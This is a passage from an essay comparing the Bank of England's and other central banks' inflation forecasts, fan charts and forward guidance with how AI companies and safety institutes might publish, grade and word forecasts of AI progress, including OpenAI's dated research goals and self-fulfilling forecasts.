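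Suppose the Bank forecasts inflation of 2%, assuming that gas prices stay flat. Gas prices then double and inflation reaches 5%. In a simple count, the forecast is a miss. But staff can put the actual gas prices into the model they used at the time. If it now gives 4.5%, they can attribute 2.5 points of the error to gas prices and only 0.5 to everything else. Bernanke recommends this kind of exercise. It is informative, but the result depends on the model being examined. If the model exaggerates the effect of gas prices, staff will attribute too much of the error to them.

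Interest rates make the forecasts even harder to grade, because the committee sets them. If it forecasts high inflation and raises rates in response, the increase may bring inflation below the forecast. Wallis therefore graded only forecasts up to a year ahead, arguing that inflation reacts too slowly for new rate decisions to matter much within that time. Two-year forecasts matter more for policy, but nobody can fully separate their errors from the effects of later rate decisions.

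The assumed path can also distort the forecast. Taylor shows that market rates have been a very poor guide to actual interest rates for 20 years. Recently they have been well above what investors say they expect. Rates that high should push inflation below the 2% target, yet the Bank still forecast that inflation would end up close to it, which made sense only if demand was about to strengthen. Demand didn't strengthen, and Taylor partly blames this for a run of errors in the same direction between February 2025 and February 2026.

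It is unclear which surprises the band is meant to cover. Britton and colleagues wrote that the fan left out uncertainty about UK interest rates. But the Bank based the fan's width on its past errors in forecasting inflation, which included the effects of wrong assumptions about rates. It would therefore be reasonable either to count or to excuse a miss caused by an unexpected rate rise.

An AI company would face this dispute whenever it released a model earlier than its forecast had assumed. It could avoid much of the trouble by also publishing an unconditional forecast that allows for its assumptions being wrong. Any outcome outside that forecast's band would be a miss, whatever the cause.

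### The record behind the bands

Past errors are a good guide to future ones only if conditions stay similar. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research, a UK research body that also began publishing inflation probabilities in 1996, based most of its early bands on errors going back to 1982, when inflation was higher. In October 1998 it predicted inflation of 2.5% a year later, with an implied 90% band of about −0.5% to 5.5%, and the outcome was 2.2%. All seven of the year-ahead outcomes that Wallis examined fell between the 43rd and 69th percentiles of the forecast distributions, so the bands were far too wide.

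Starting the record later solves this problem but leaves fewer errors to work with. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, an estimate of their standard deviation is typically off by about 16% with 20 errors and about a third with five. Collecting 20 errors from year-ahead forecasts takes 20 years if the forecast periods don't overlap. The Bank's economists, who had six years of data in 2005, noted that year that researchers who evaluate two-year forecasts usually want at least 20.

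The past errors must also come from forecasts of the same thing. When the government changed the Bank's target to a different price index in December 2003, the Bank had no record of forecasting the new index, so it used its errors from forecasting the old one. That was reasonable, because both indexes measured consumer prices and the old one was never revised. METR's time horizon has neither a long history nor a fixed set of tasks. An issuer of AI forecasts could copy the Bank's formula immediately, but for years it would have to choose σ1 and σ2 largely by judgement, and it should tell readers that.

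## What the inflation misses did to the Bank's credibility and its fan charts

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and fall back towards 2% by the end of 2023, but it reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022. Public satisfaction with the Bank fell to a record low, and an outside reviewer advised it to drop its fan charts. In April 2026 the Bank published a report with no central forecast. It restored both the central forecast and the fan charts three months later.

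No experiment could create a forecast miss this large with real money at stake. But the miss coincided with the highest inflation in four decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage to the Bank's credibility came from the forecast rather than from the inflation itself.

### An error of eight percentage points

The August 2021 forecast put inflation at about 2.6% in late 2022, which was 8.2 percentage points too low. Inflation did not get close to the forecast path again until mid-2024, according to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report*. Later forecasts also did badly. The table shows the typical error in the Bank's inflation forecasts in percentage points, measured by root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.

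| Forecast horizon | 2015 to 2019 | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| One year | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Two years | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| Three years | 0.5 | 4.8 |

Inflation in late 2022 was about 10.8%, far above any band that the Bank's past errors could have justified. A symmetrical 90% band would have had to run from about −5.6% to 10.8% to include it. Even if forecast errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, more than three times the typical year-ahead error before the pandemic, the chance of inflation that high would have been about one in 50,000.

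The inflation fans could still pass calibration tests over the whole period from 2004 because these tests count misses regardless of size. Twenty years of quarterly forecasts with 90% bands should produce about eight misses, and one large shock can cause several of them. The public probably cares much more about the size of the misses than the number.

In the *Forecast Evaluation Report*, Bank staff graded only the central forecasts and left out the fan charts. Readers who want to know how the bands performed have to rely on separate research, such as the comparison by Aikman and colleagues.

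### Bad luck and wrong models

Bank staff broke down the 8.2-point error by cause. When they reran the August 2021 forecast with actual energy prices, forecast inflation was about 4 points higher. By the third quarter of 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the gas price the Bank had taken from futures markets was 77% below the actual price.

Staff attribute almost 3 more points to the prices of other goods the UK imports. The Bank's usual models would have predicted nearly 1 of those points from the rise in world export prices. The other 2 arose because those increases reached UK consumers faster and more fully than the models assumed.

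So nearly 5 of the 8 points came from price rises that the Bank had not foreseen, and about 2 came from misjudging their consequences. This split is rough, because staff calculated the energy effect with a model they had improved after the shock, and the 2021 model might not have done as well even with the right energy prices. The Bank also raised interest rates by 5.15 percentage points, when markets had expected 0.45, and this held inflation down. Taylor objects to calling the unforeseeable part a failure, and compares doing so to marking students' homework against the wrong week's answers.

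That defence works less well for the forecasts that followed. Since August 2021, inflation has been nearly 2 percentage points higher on average than the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts. Energy prices can't explain this, because they later fell faster than the Bank had assumed. Staff mainly suspect second-round effects, in which workers win higher pay to make up for higher prices and firms then raise prices again. In late 2022, the Bank also forecast a prolonged fall in output that never happened.

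Other forecasters did no better. Between 2015 and 2025, a simple statistical model that used only past inflation had typical year-ahead errors about 20% larger than the Bank's, and the average outside forecaster had errors about 10% larger. At two and three years ahead, all three were about equally accurate. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), an academic response to the Bernanke review, also concludes that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks.

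The Bank got little credit in the press for admitting its errors. Yahoo Finance's *Bank of England admits inflation bungle* (2026) led with the admission that forecasts had repeatedly been too low. An AI company that grades its own forecasts honestly should expect similar headlines, which is one reason to commit to publication before the grades are known.

### Satisfaction and expectations

Since 1999 the Bank has regularly surveyed the public on whether they are satisfied with how it sets interest rates to control inflation. In May 2022, for the first time, more people were dissatisfied than satisfied. By August 2023 the gap had reached a record 21 percentage points. It narrowed in early 2024 as inflation fell.

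The timing suggests that the forecasts were not the main cause. The worst miss was in late 2022, but satisfaction was lowest in August 2023, when the Bank's interest rate peaked at 5.25%. By then many households faced higher prices and higher mortgage payments, so they had good reason to be unhappy with the Bank even if they had never seen its forecasts. The survey question also does not mention forecasting.

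To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare how far satisfaction fell in Britain with how far it fell in a country where inflation rose just as much but the central bank had forecast it. Such a country is hard to find because the major central banks all missed the surge, which also helps to excuse the Bank's forecasters.

Inflation expectations are more reassuring. In the Bank's August 2022 survey, the median respondent expected inflation of 4.9% over the coming year, a record, but actual inflation was about 10%. When energy prices jumped again in 2026, some measures of household expectations rose sharply, according to the Bank's April report. Financial market participants raised their inflation forecast for the year ahead from 2.2% to 2.8% but still expected 2% in three years.

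After years of poor forecasts, professionals still believed that the Bank would meet its inflation target. That shows confidence in the Bank's willingness to raise interest rates, not necessarily in its forecasts. A safety institute has no tool like interest rates, so it would have less to fall back on if its forecasts lost credibility.

The Bank thinks that high inflation has made people pay more attention to prices. In its November 2026 report, it warns that companies may now be readier to raise prices and workers to bargain for higher pay. This too is a reaction to inflation itself, and would probably have happened even if the Bank had forecast the surge perfectly.

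### Bernanke's review

In July 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting. Bernanke and a small team held about 60 interviews and compared the Bank's record since 2015 with those of six other central banks: the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the central banks of Canada, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden. Accuracy had worsened to a similar degree at all of them.

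In December 2021 the European Central Bank's staff forecast that inflation would average 3.2% in 2022, but it averaged 8.4%. In the same month the median Federal Reserve policymaker expected inflation of 2.6% by the end of 2022 on the Fed's preferred measure, but it was nearly 6%. The forecasts use different measures and dates, so we can't use them to rank the three banks.

Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable. The errors were also closely correlated across countries, which suggests that global shocks were the main cause. But shared weaknesses in forecasting could also produce correlated errors, and Bernanke allowed that any faults in method were common to central banks in general. AI forecasters should be equally careful about defending a miss by pointing out that others made it too. If they all extend the same trend line, they will all miss together, and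 their agreement will be weak evidence that the miss was unavoidable.

The review's harshest criticism was of the Bank's forecasting system. Some important software was out of date, and years of makeshift fixes had made the system so unwieldy that staff struggled to produce alternative scenarios or learn from their errors. Staff also built each forecast by making small changes to the last one, which Bernanke warned can make forecasters slower to recognize a change in how the economy works. Routine forecasts are particularly exposed to this risk because an issuer that publishes every quarter always has a recent forecast to adjust.

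Bernanke recommended dropping the fan charts. He argued that they had weak conceptual foundations and gave readers little information that the Bank could not convey more directly. He wanted the Bank instead to explain the main risks in words and publish selected scenarios alongside its central forecast. The scenarios could show the public how the Bank would respond if, for example, energy prices rose again or one of its main assumptions proved wrong.

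### Critics and defenders of the fan

Much of the criticism concerned the skew, which the committee set by judgement. In November 2022 the Bank's deputy governor Dave Ramsden said the inflation fan had a "historically large skew", which the committee used to quantify the risk that inflation would persist. The Bank in effect published a second forecast in the fan's shading, higher than the one in its central line. Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* argues that the chart helped hide "mortgage dominance", the idea that concern for mortgage borrowers limits how far the Bank will raise interest rates.

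Aikman and colleagues, in slides from December 2025, make the less political objection that the old fan charts blurred past forecast errors with judgement. If inflation then ended up outside the band, outsiders could not easily tell whether the formula or the committee's judgement was at fault.

Taylor accepts this criticism of how the Bank made its fans but defends the fan chart itself. With the chart, the Bank acknowledged uncertainty, could show when risks were lopsided, and reminded readers that point forecasts are fragile. Taylor cites the experiment by McMahon and colleagues in support. Taylor argues that removing the chart does not remove the uncertainty, and may make forecasts seem so precise that ordinary errors damage the Bank's credibility.

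Bernanke and Taylor disagree less than they seem to, because Bernanke objects to the fan charts the Bank published, while Taylor mainly defends what a well-made one could do. The experiments support Taylor's view that people can use a fan chart, but they do not address Bernanke's point that the public rarely looks at one.

### Three scenarios and no forecast

The Bank did not fully follow Bernanke's advice on fan charts. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, called a move away from them the biggest of the planned changes, according to Today in the Markets. But *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) announced in October 2025 that the Bank would keep them "for now". The charts' width would be based only on past forecast errors, and the committee would describe the balance of risks in words instead of adjusting the skew.

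The central forecast also changed from the committee's "best collective judgement" to a projection, based on a staff proposal, that a majority of the committee considers a reasonable baseline. The nine members can agree on this more easily, but it is harder to hold them accountable for it, because a member can call a baseline reasonable without expecting it to come true.

Then war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. The Bank's February 2026 forecast had inflation reaching the 2% target in April, but it was 2.8%. In its April report, the Bank published three scenarios and said that none of them was its central projection, so it had nothing to draw a fan chart around.

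| April 2026 scenario | Energy prices | Second-round effects | Inflation in mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow futures markets | None | 2.9% |
| B | Stay higher for longer | Modest | 3.2% |
| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Strong | 5.6% |

The Bank had done something similar only once in recent memory. In May 2020, it replaced its central forecast and fan chart with a single "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic. That scenario was still the committee's best guess, as Taylor points out, whereas none of the three scenarios in April 2026 was.

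In a June speech, Taylor described the drawbacks of the change. Each scenario altered both energy prices and second-round effects, so readers could not tell how much each of the two factors contributed. People may also wrongly assume that the middle scenario of three is the most likely, a point Taylor credits to the former committee member Charles Goodhart. And staff need a baseline to build a scenario. Taylor showed that the usual baseline for April, which would have combined market energy prices with the standard judgement about second-round effects, lay between scenarios A and B. The Bank could have published that forecast in April, but readers instead saw it two months later in one member's speech.

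The central projection returned in July with two scenarios and fan charts, and the November report kept the same format. The fan charts were therefore missing from only one edition.

### Why nobody can score a bare scenario

By November 2026 the Bank expected inflation of around 5% in mid-2027. Even if that turns out to be right, it will be hard to judge whether the April report was good. The outcome would be well above scenarios A and B and a little below C, so the scenarios covered it, but they would also have covered 3% or 4%. The report is consistent with the Bank having privately thought in April that inflation near 5% had a 5% chance, in which case it was badly surprised, or a 30% chance, in which case it was not.

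Taylor says that the energy prices in Scenario C were at roughly the 95th percentile of what options markets then implied. This gives traders' probability for one of the scenario's assumptions, but not the committee's probability for inflation of 5.6%.

The issuer has to divide the possible outcomes into ranges and attach a percentage to each range rather than to each scenario, because a scenario is a single path and inflation has almost no chance of following any path exactly. In April the Bank could have given, say, a 45% chance that inflation in mid-2027 would be below 3%, a 40% chance of 3% to 4.5%, and a 15% chance of anything higher. If inflation then reached 5%, the Brier score for the top range would be (0.15 − 1)², or 0.72. A rival who had given that range 40% would get a better score of 0.36. One result proves little, but readers could compare the two forecasters over many editions.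 Taylor suggests a version of this, with guidance on how the risks divide between the scenarios.

Researchers can still test part of a scenario if its assumptions come true. If energy prices follow the path in Scenario C and inflation reaches only 4%, the Bank has probably overestimated how much energy prices raise inflation. This tests the Bank's understanding of cause and effect, but not its judgment of how likely the scenario was.

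A scenario can be useful even if it can't be graded. In July the Bank of England published an adverse scenario in which gas prices were about 60% above the central path. By late October, gas futures prices had risen by slightly more than that. Anyone who had planned for the adverse scenario already had a rough idea of what would follow, including inflation of about 4% in the third quarter of 2027, compared with 2.6% in the July central forecast.

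The same report shows a weakness in the new fan charts. The Bank said in July that strong inflationary pressure was a greater risk than weak pressure, yet its fan, built only from past errors, did not show this. When economists eventually grade that fan, they will learn whether the formula works but not whether the committee was right about the balance of risks, which it described only in words.

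### Copying the older model

Critics of the Bank's original fan chart complained most that its band mixed a formula with judgement. An organisation that publishes AI forecasts could avoid this problem by publishing the two separately. For example, a safety institute might publish a 90% band for the time horizon based on past errors, then give its own probability that the outcome will be above the band. If the formula implies 5% and the institute says 15%, readers can see how far its judgement departs from the record, and can later grade each one.

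The institute would also need a rule for emergencies. The Bank withdrew its central forecast in May 2020 and April 2026, when the outlook had just become much more uncertain and a wide band would have been very informative. The institute would be tempted to do the same in the week after a new model broke the trend. It could promise to widen the band in such cases and never omit it, so that the series had no gaps and a later evaluation could not leave out the hardest quarters.

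The Bank's best defence after 2022 was that simple models and outside forecasters had done no better. It could make that case because economists had been recording rival forecasts for decades. Few such records exist for AI. An issuer of AI forecasts could start one in its first edition by printing a simple extrapolation of the trend and a few outside forecasts beside its own, so that the comparison is available if its forecast later misses.

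## What went wrong when central banks gave guidance about their own actions

A central bank can only influence inflation, but it sets its own interest rate. Central banks sometimes tell the public where that rate is heading, which economists call forward guidance, and many people hear this as a promise. The central banks of Britain and Australia kept to the conditions they had announced but misjudged when those conditions would be met, and the public accused them of breaking their word. AI companies risk the same reaction when they forecast their own progress, because they decide what to build and when to release it. OpenAI has set dates for two of its research goals and has declared the first one met.

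### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of guidance. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast of the economy and the central bank's likely response. Odyssean guidance is a commitment, named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not leave his ship when he heard the Sirens.

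When a central bank's interest rate is already near zero and can hardly go lower, the bank can still encourage spending by promising to keep the rate low even after inflation picks up. If people believe the promise, they expect higher inflation, which makes borrowing cheaper in real terms today. But by the time the promise falls due, it has already encouraged that spending, and the central bank would rather raise rates to control inflation, with only its reputation to hold it to the promise.

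The same words can be read as a promise or a forecast. In January 2012 the US Federal Reserve said it expected to keep its rate exceptionally low until at least "late 2014". Campbell and colleagues point out that this could be a promise, or it could describe what the Fed would normally do in an economy as weak as the one it was forecasting. One of them regularly attended the Fed's rate-setting meetings, but they deliberately used only public information, which was consistent with both readings.

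Professional forecasters seem to treat central bank guidance partly as news about the economy. Between 1994 and 2007, when the Fed unexpectedly signalled higher rates, forecasters predicted lower unemployment and higher inflation than they had before. Higher rates should have the opposite effects, so the forecasters had probably concluded that the Fed knew something encouraging about the economy. Outsiders are likely to treat the dates an AI company gives similarly, as evidence about models they cannot see.

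### Why people hear a promise

Ben Broadbent, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, compared a central bank to the skipper of a boat in a changeable wind. The skipper has full control of the tiller but can't say where the tiller will be in an hour, because that depends on the wind. In *Reliable partners*, Broadbent (2022) argues that nearly all real guidance has been Delphic, meaning a conditional forecast rather than a commitment, and that listeners forget the condition. He suggests that people may find abstract conditional statements hard to follow, or may dislike uncertainty so much that they hear the fixed plan they were hoping for.

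In July 2015, the Bank of England's governor, Mark Carney, said that the decision on when to start raising rates would "likely come into sharper relief around the turn of the year". He immediately added that shocks could easily change the timing. They did, and critics accused him of misleading people.

Newspapers can also leave out the conditions attached to guidance. In autumn 2024 the Bank set out three scenarios, each with a different course for interest rates. Robinson, in *BOE's New Scenarios Risk Clouding Rate Message*, describes two newspaper interviews with Carney's successor, Andrew Bailey, that did not clearly mention the scenarios. One quoted Bailey as saying the Bank could be "a bit more aggressive" in cutting rates, and the other stressed that cuts would be gradual. The pound fell after the first remark and stayed down until the Bank's chief economist gave a speech the next day.

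The problem is worse because the central bank sets the interest rates it is forecasting. It can point to a war or a bad harvest if inflation misses a forecast, but if interest rates rise earlier than it forecast, everyone can see that the central bank raised them.

### Britain's 7% threshold

In August 2013, UK unemployment had been around 8% for four years and the Bank of England's interest rate was 0.5%. The Bank's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) announced that the Bank did not intend to raise the rate at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Any of three "knockouts" would cancel this guidance: a forecast that inflation would more likely than not be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months, a loss of public confidence in the inflation target, or a serious threat to financial stability. The document called 7% a "threshold", not a "trigger", meaning that the Bank would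 then reconsider its rate but would not necessarily raise it.

Mainly Macro (2013), the blog of the economist Simon Wren-Lewis, noted that the Bank did not expect unemployment to fall below 7% until 2016. By November the Bank had brought its forecast forward to the third quarter of 2015 in one scenario and the last quarter of 2014 in another, according to Jones (2013), in *BoE*. Unemployment fell below 7% in February 2014. The Independent reported that Carney had to overhaul the policy six months after launching it.

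Many observers had taken 7% unemployment as a trigger for raising rates and were confused when rates did not rise. In the UK Parliament's *Uncorrected transcript of oral evidence*, the economist Jens Larsen told MPs that people in the markets found the guidance had "created more confusion", including over whether 7% was a threshold or a trigger. One MP later compared the Bank to an unreliable boyfriend. The Bank did not begin raising rates until November 2017, more than three and a half years after unemployment crossed the threshold.

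Carney (2018) defended the policy in *Guidance, Contingencies and Brexit*, citing surveys in which almost half of companies expected rates to stay low for longer because of the guidance, and most said it had made them more confident about the economy. Going by its past behaviour, the Bank would have raised rates by two to three percentage points by the end of 2014, yet market expectations stayed low as unemployment fell. This is good evidence that companies and investors understood the main message, although it comes from the governor who introduced the policy. Bailey has been less enthusiastic, saying that forward guidance "tends to overstay its welcome" (investingLive, *BOE's Bailey*, 2024).

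The guidance had combined a rule with a forecast. The Bank followed the rule and did not raise rates before unemployment reached 7%. But the forecast was wrong by about two years, and once unemployment had crossed the threshold, people could no longer use the rule to predict what the Bank would do. An AI company that ties a decision to a test score could have the same problem. If it says it will reconsider its safeguards when a model scores 70, and a model reaches that score two years early, people will want to know what happens next, so the company should explain this when it announces the threshold.

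### Australia and "2024 at the earliest"

The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) first tied its guidance to economic conditions and later added a date. In March 2020 it said it would not raise its interest rate until there was progress towards full employment and it was confident that inflation would stay between 2% and 3%. In October its governor, Philip Lowe, said in a speech that the bank did not expect to raise the rate for at least three years. From February 2021 the bank said in its official statements that it did not expect to meet its conditions "until 2024 at the earliest".

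The date followed from the condition and the RBA's economic forecast, so in Campbell and colleagues' terms it was Delphic. But the RBA was also buying government bonds to hold the interest rate on three-year debt near 0.1%, which made the date look like a commitment. When a journalist asked Lowe about a "3 to 4 year pledge" in February 2021, he replied, "I haven't pledged anything", but the public remembered the 2024 date without its conditions.

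The economy recovered much faster than the RBA had forecast. The RBA dropped the date from its official statement in November 2021 and began raising its rate in May 2022. The rate had reached 2.85% by that November. Many people had taken out mortgages expecting rates to stay unchanged until 2024. SBS quotes Lowe's apology to a Senate committee: "I'm sorry that people listened to what we've said and acted on that". He also told the senators that the public "didn't get the caveats", according to *Australia’s top central banker apologizes for past rate guidance*.

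The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA’s Approach to Forward Guidance* found that the bank's guidance had helped to lower borrowing costs early in the pandemic, though it could not separate this effect from those of the bank's other measures. It also acknowledged considerable damage to the bank's reputation and concluded that a shorter or less specific timeframe would have been better.

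The RBA's most useful admission for AI forecasters is that it considered describing the uncertainties more fully but worried that this would "muddy" its message of support for the economy. In public it discussed its central forecast and worse outcomes, but did not explain what it would do if the recovery was unexpectedly strong. It wanted the forecast to reassure borrowers, and an error band would have made it less reassuring. An AI company that uses a predicted date to attract investors or staff has a similar reason to leave out the error band.

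An independent panel, the RBA Review, was more critical of how the RBA had made the decision. According to its *Review of the Reserve Bank of Australia* (2023), board members received no written briefing on the three-year date before Lowe announced it, even though staff had warned them in 2019 about the risks of calendar-based guidance. In August and November 2020, the board had looked at scenarios with higher inflation, but these did not cover what it would mean for interest rates.

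The panel thought the RBA could have limited the damage by updating its guidance as the outlook improved. The Bank of Canada also gave a date three years away in October 2020, but brought it forward twice in 2021. The RBA could also have listened more to outsiders. Around February 2021, the month the RBA adopted its 2024 date, financial markets began to price in some chance of an earlier rate rise.

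### Did guidance make the Federal Reserve late?

The Federal Reserve said in September 2020 that it expected to keep its rate near zero until the labour market had recovered and inflation had reached 2% and was on course to exceed it moderately for some time. It had previously acted on forecasts of inflation, but now it would wait for inflation itself to rise. Fed officials also publish their individual interest rate expectations in a chart called the dot plot. In early 2021 the median official expected no rise until after 2023. The Fed raised its rate in March 2022, when inflation was already far above 2%.

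Some observers think the guidance itself delayed the response. In its review, the Reserve Bank of Australia cites a speech by Fed governor Michelle Bowman as an example of this criticism. The argument is plausible because interest rates take time to affect prices, so a central bank that waits until inflation has risen will be late in controlling it.

But the Fed's forecasts could have caused much of the delay even without guidance. In December 2021 its policymakers still greatly underestimated inflation for 2022. Officials who expected inflation to fall had little reason to hurry, whatever they had said a year earlier.

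The two explanations are hard to separate because guidance can also affect how willing a forecaster is to change its mind. A review of the RBA's misjudgement of inflation, reported by InvestorDaily, suggested that the dated guidance and the bond-yield target may have made the bank less open to early signs of rising prices. Similarly, once an AI company's leaders have announced a date, staff may hesitate to produce a forecast that contradicts it.

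### The case for publishing a path

A few central banks routinely forecast their own interest rates. New Zealand's has done so since 1997, Norway's since 2005 and Sweden's since 2007. They publish the expected path alongside their forecasts for growth and inflation, and Broadbent grants that seeing these together can help people understand how the central bank reacts to events. Each new forecast replaces the last, so the central bank can change the path without announcing that it has abandoned a policy.

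From April 2020, Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, forecast that its interest rate would be zero for about the next three years. In February 2022 it still expected no rise until the second half of 2024, but it raised the rate in late April. The table compares this miss with the others.

| Central bank | What it expected | What happened | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, August 2013 | Unemployment below 7% in 2016 | February 2014 | At least 23 months |
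| Reserve Bank of Australia, February 2021 | First rate rise in 2024 or later | May 2022 | At least 20 months |
| US Federal Reserve, early 2021 | First rate rise after 2023 (median official) | March 2022 | At least 21 months |
| Riksbank, February 2022 | First rate rise in the second half of 2024 | April 2022 | At least 26 months |

The Riksbank's miss was the largest of the four, and it came only about two months after the forecast. A regular schedule lets the issuer correct a path often, but it doesn't make the path accurate. The last three misses also shared a cause, the rapid recovery from the pandemic, so they are weak evidence of how often such paths fail in normal times.

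The RBA's review cites Hofmann and Xia, among others, who found that guidance usually moves short- and medium-term interest rates more than long-term ones. Investors apparently give less weight to what a central bank says about distant years, which seems wise given the misses above. Campbell and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2007 the Fed signalled about 80% of its departures from its usual behaviour at least one quarter in advance.

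Even guidance that named dates has had some success. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, estimate that the Fed's guidance in the first years after the 2008 crisis did worse than a simple rule would have. From late 2011, after the Fed had started to name dates, its commitments seem to have raised economic activity and brought inflation closer to target.

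Central bankers still disagree about whether to publish a path for interest rates. Bruce and Schomberg (2022) report Broadbent's warning that people might view a published path as a promise. The RBA decided against publishing one. It now prefers to publish its economic forecasts, explain how it makes decisions and let others work out the timing of rate changes. It would consider stronger guidance again if its rate were near zero.

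### OpenAI's dated goals

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered questions on a livestream. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Altman as saying "we think it is plausible that by September of next year" OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant", followed by a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman also called these objectives the "core thrust of our research program".

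Journalists made this sound firmer. The Information called it a "very specific prediction", and the headline of Harvey (2025), *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, called it a plan. "Plausible" could mean a 30% chance or an 80% chance, and readers could not learn which from either article.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the results and graded them itself. The panel that reviewed the RBA made the same objection when it likened the bank's internal reviews to "grading one's own exam".

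OpenAI may well be right that it has met its goal, but the definition makes the claim hard to dispute. It sets no required success rate, so it is unclear whether a system that completed 40% of such tasks would qualify. "Under human direction" also leaves open how much help a researcher may give before the work stops counting as the system's own.

The second goal is vaguer and matters more. Pachocki described the 2028 researcher as "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". That leaves open how large the projects must be and whether one success is enough. A system that finished one month-long project after 20 failed attempts might qualify.

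### Forecast, target or commitment

OpenAI's two dates are most accurately described as targets. Altman's word "plausible" is the language of a forecast, but the "core thrust" of a research programme is a target, and OpenAI now calls both dates goals. Neither date is an Odyssean commitment, because OpenAI has not bound itself to meet it or promised anyone compensation if it is late.

The difference will matter if OpenAI slows down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until AI developers share safety standards. OpenAI has said it will slow or stop work that it cannot make safe enough, and it paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. If a longer pause delayed the automated researcher to 2029, people who had taken the date as a promise would see a failure, even though OpenAI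 might have made the right decision. The company could prevent this by stating now that safety takes priority over the date.

The promise to slow down is closer to Odyssean guidance, and it has the weakness that Campbell and colleagues describe. The promise helps OpenAI now by reassuring the public and regulators, but keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage later, when a capable model is ready and competitors are close behind. OpenAI will then be tempted to decide that its safeguards are good enough. The promise would be more credible if OpenAI specified in advance what evidence would oblige it to stop.

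OpenAI could remove most of the ambiguity by publishing three separate statements. The details here are invented:

- **Forecast.** "There is a 60% chance that by 31 March 2028 our best system will complete at least half of a fixed set of research projects without human help. Each project would take one of our researchers about a month."
- **Target.** "We are trying to build this system by that date, and we will accept a delay if our safeguards are not ready."
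- **Commitment.** "We will not let this system train its successor until an outside assessor has confirmed that the safeguards work."

The 60% probability would already account for a possible safety pause. If OpenAI paused and missed the date, the miss would count against the forecast, but OpenAI would not have broken a promise. OpenAI should also update the probability every quarter, because the RBA's worst mistake was to keep repeating its 2024 date while the evidence changed.

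The wording would matter little if OpenAI still assessed its own system. An outside assessor could choose the projects in advance, keep them secret from the people training the system, and publish the result whether or not the system passed. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders the necessary access, but OpenAI would need to agree beforehand that it could not withhold the result.

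## Forecasts that change their own outcomes

An AI company can make its own forecast come true by choosing when to release a model. An outside forecaster has no such control, but people may act on its forecast. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) explains that he meant a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. A self-defeating forecast leads people to act in ways that make it false, as when a warning prompts precautions that prevent the harm.

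A forecaster can in theory allow for these reactions and still be right, but this is hard because the forecaster has to know how people will react, and it is rarely clear from past cases how much of an outcome was due to the forecast.

### How a public forecast can still be correct

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked in *The Predictability of Social Events* whether a forecast can be correct if publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose a safety institute publishes a probability p for an event, and R(p) is the probability of the event once people have reacted to the forecast. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p.

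In two invented examples, R(p) is the probability of an event after a forecast of p is published. The first event is a company automating most of its research within two years. A higher forecast attracts more investment, so R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The second is a serious AI accident within a year. A higher forecast leads to more precautions, so R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of automation | Actual chance of an accident |
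|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% |

In both cases 40% is the only correct forecast. If an institute privately expected a 60% chance of an accident and published that figure, publication would cut the chance to 30% and the institute would look alarmist.

At least one correct forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the actual chance jump. If the institute publishes 0%, the actual chance can't be lower than the forecast, and if it publishes 100%, the actual chance can't be higher. The two must therefore be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%.

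Someone grading the two 40% forecasts would find them equally good. But the first raised the chance of automation to 40%, from the 20% it would have been if everyone thought automation impossible, and the second lowered the chance of an accident from 60% to 40%. A good calibration record therefore doesn't show whether publishing the forecasts did any good.

The argument has two weaknesses. One is that the forecaster has to know R. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist that no one can find. A new issuer of AI forecasts would have no record from which to estimate how far people will believe it.

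R may also jump. Suppose a government bans a dangerous type of training if the forecast risk is 50% or more, and that an accident is certain without the ban and impossible with it. An accident then follows any forecast below 50%, and none follows a forecast of 50% or more, so every possible forecast is wrong. Economists disagree about how common such failures are. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct version. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in a well-behaved model economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

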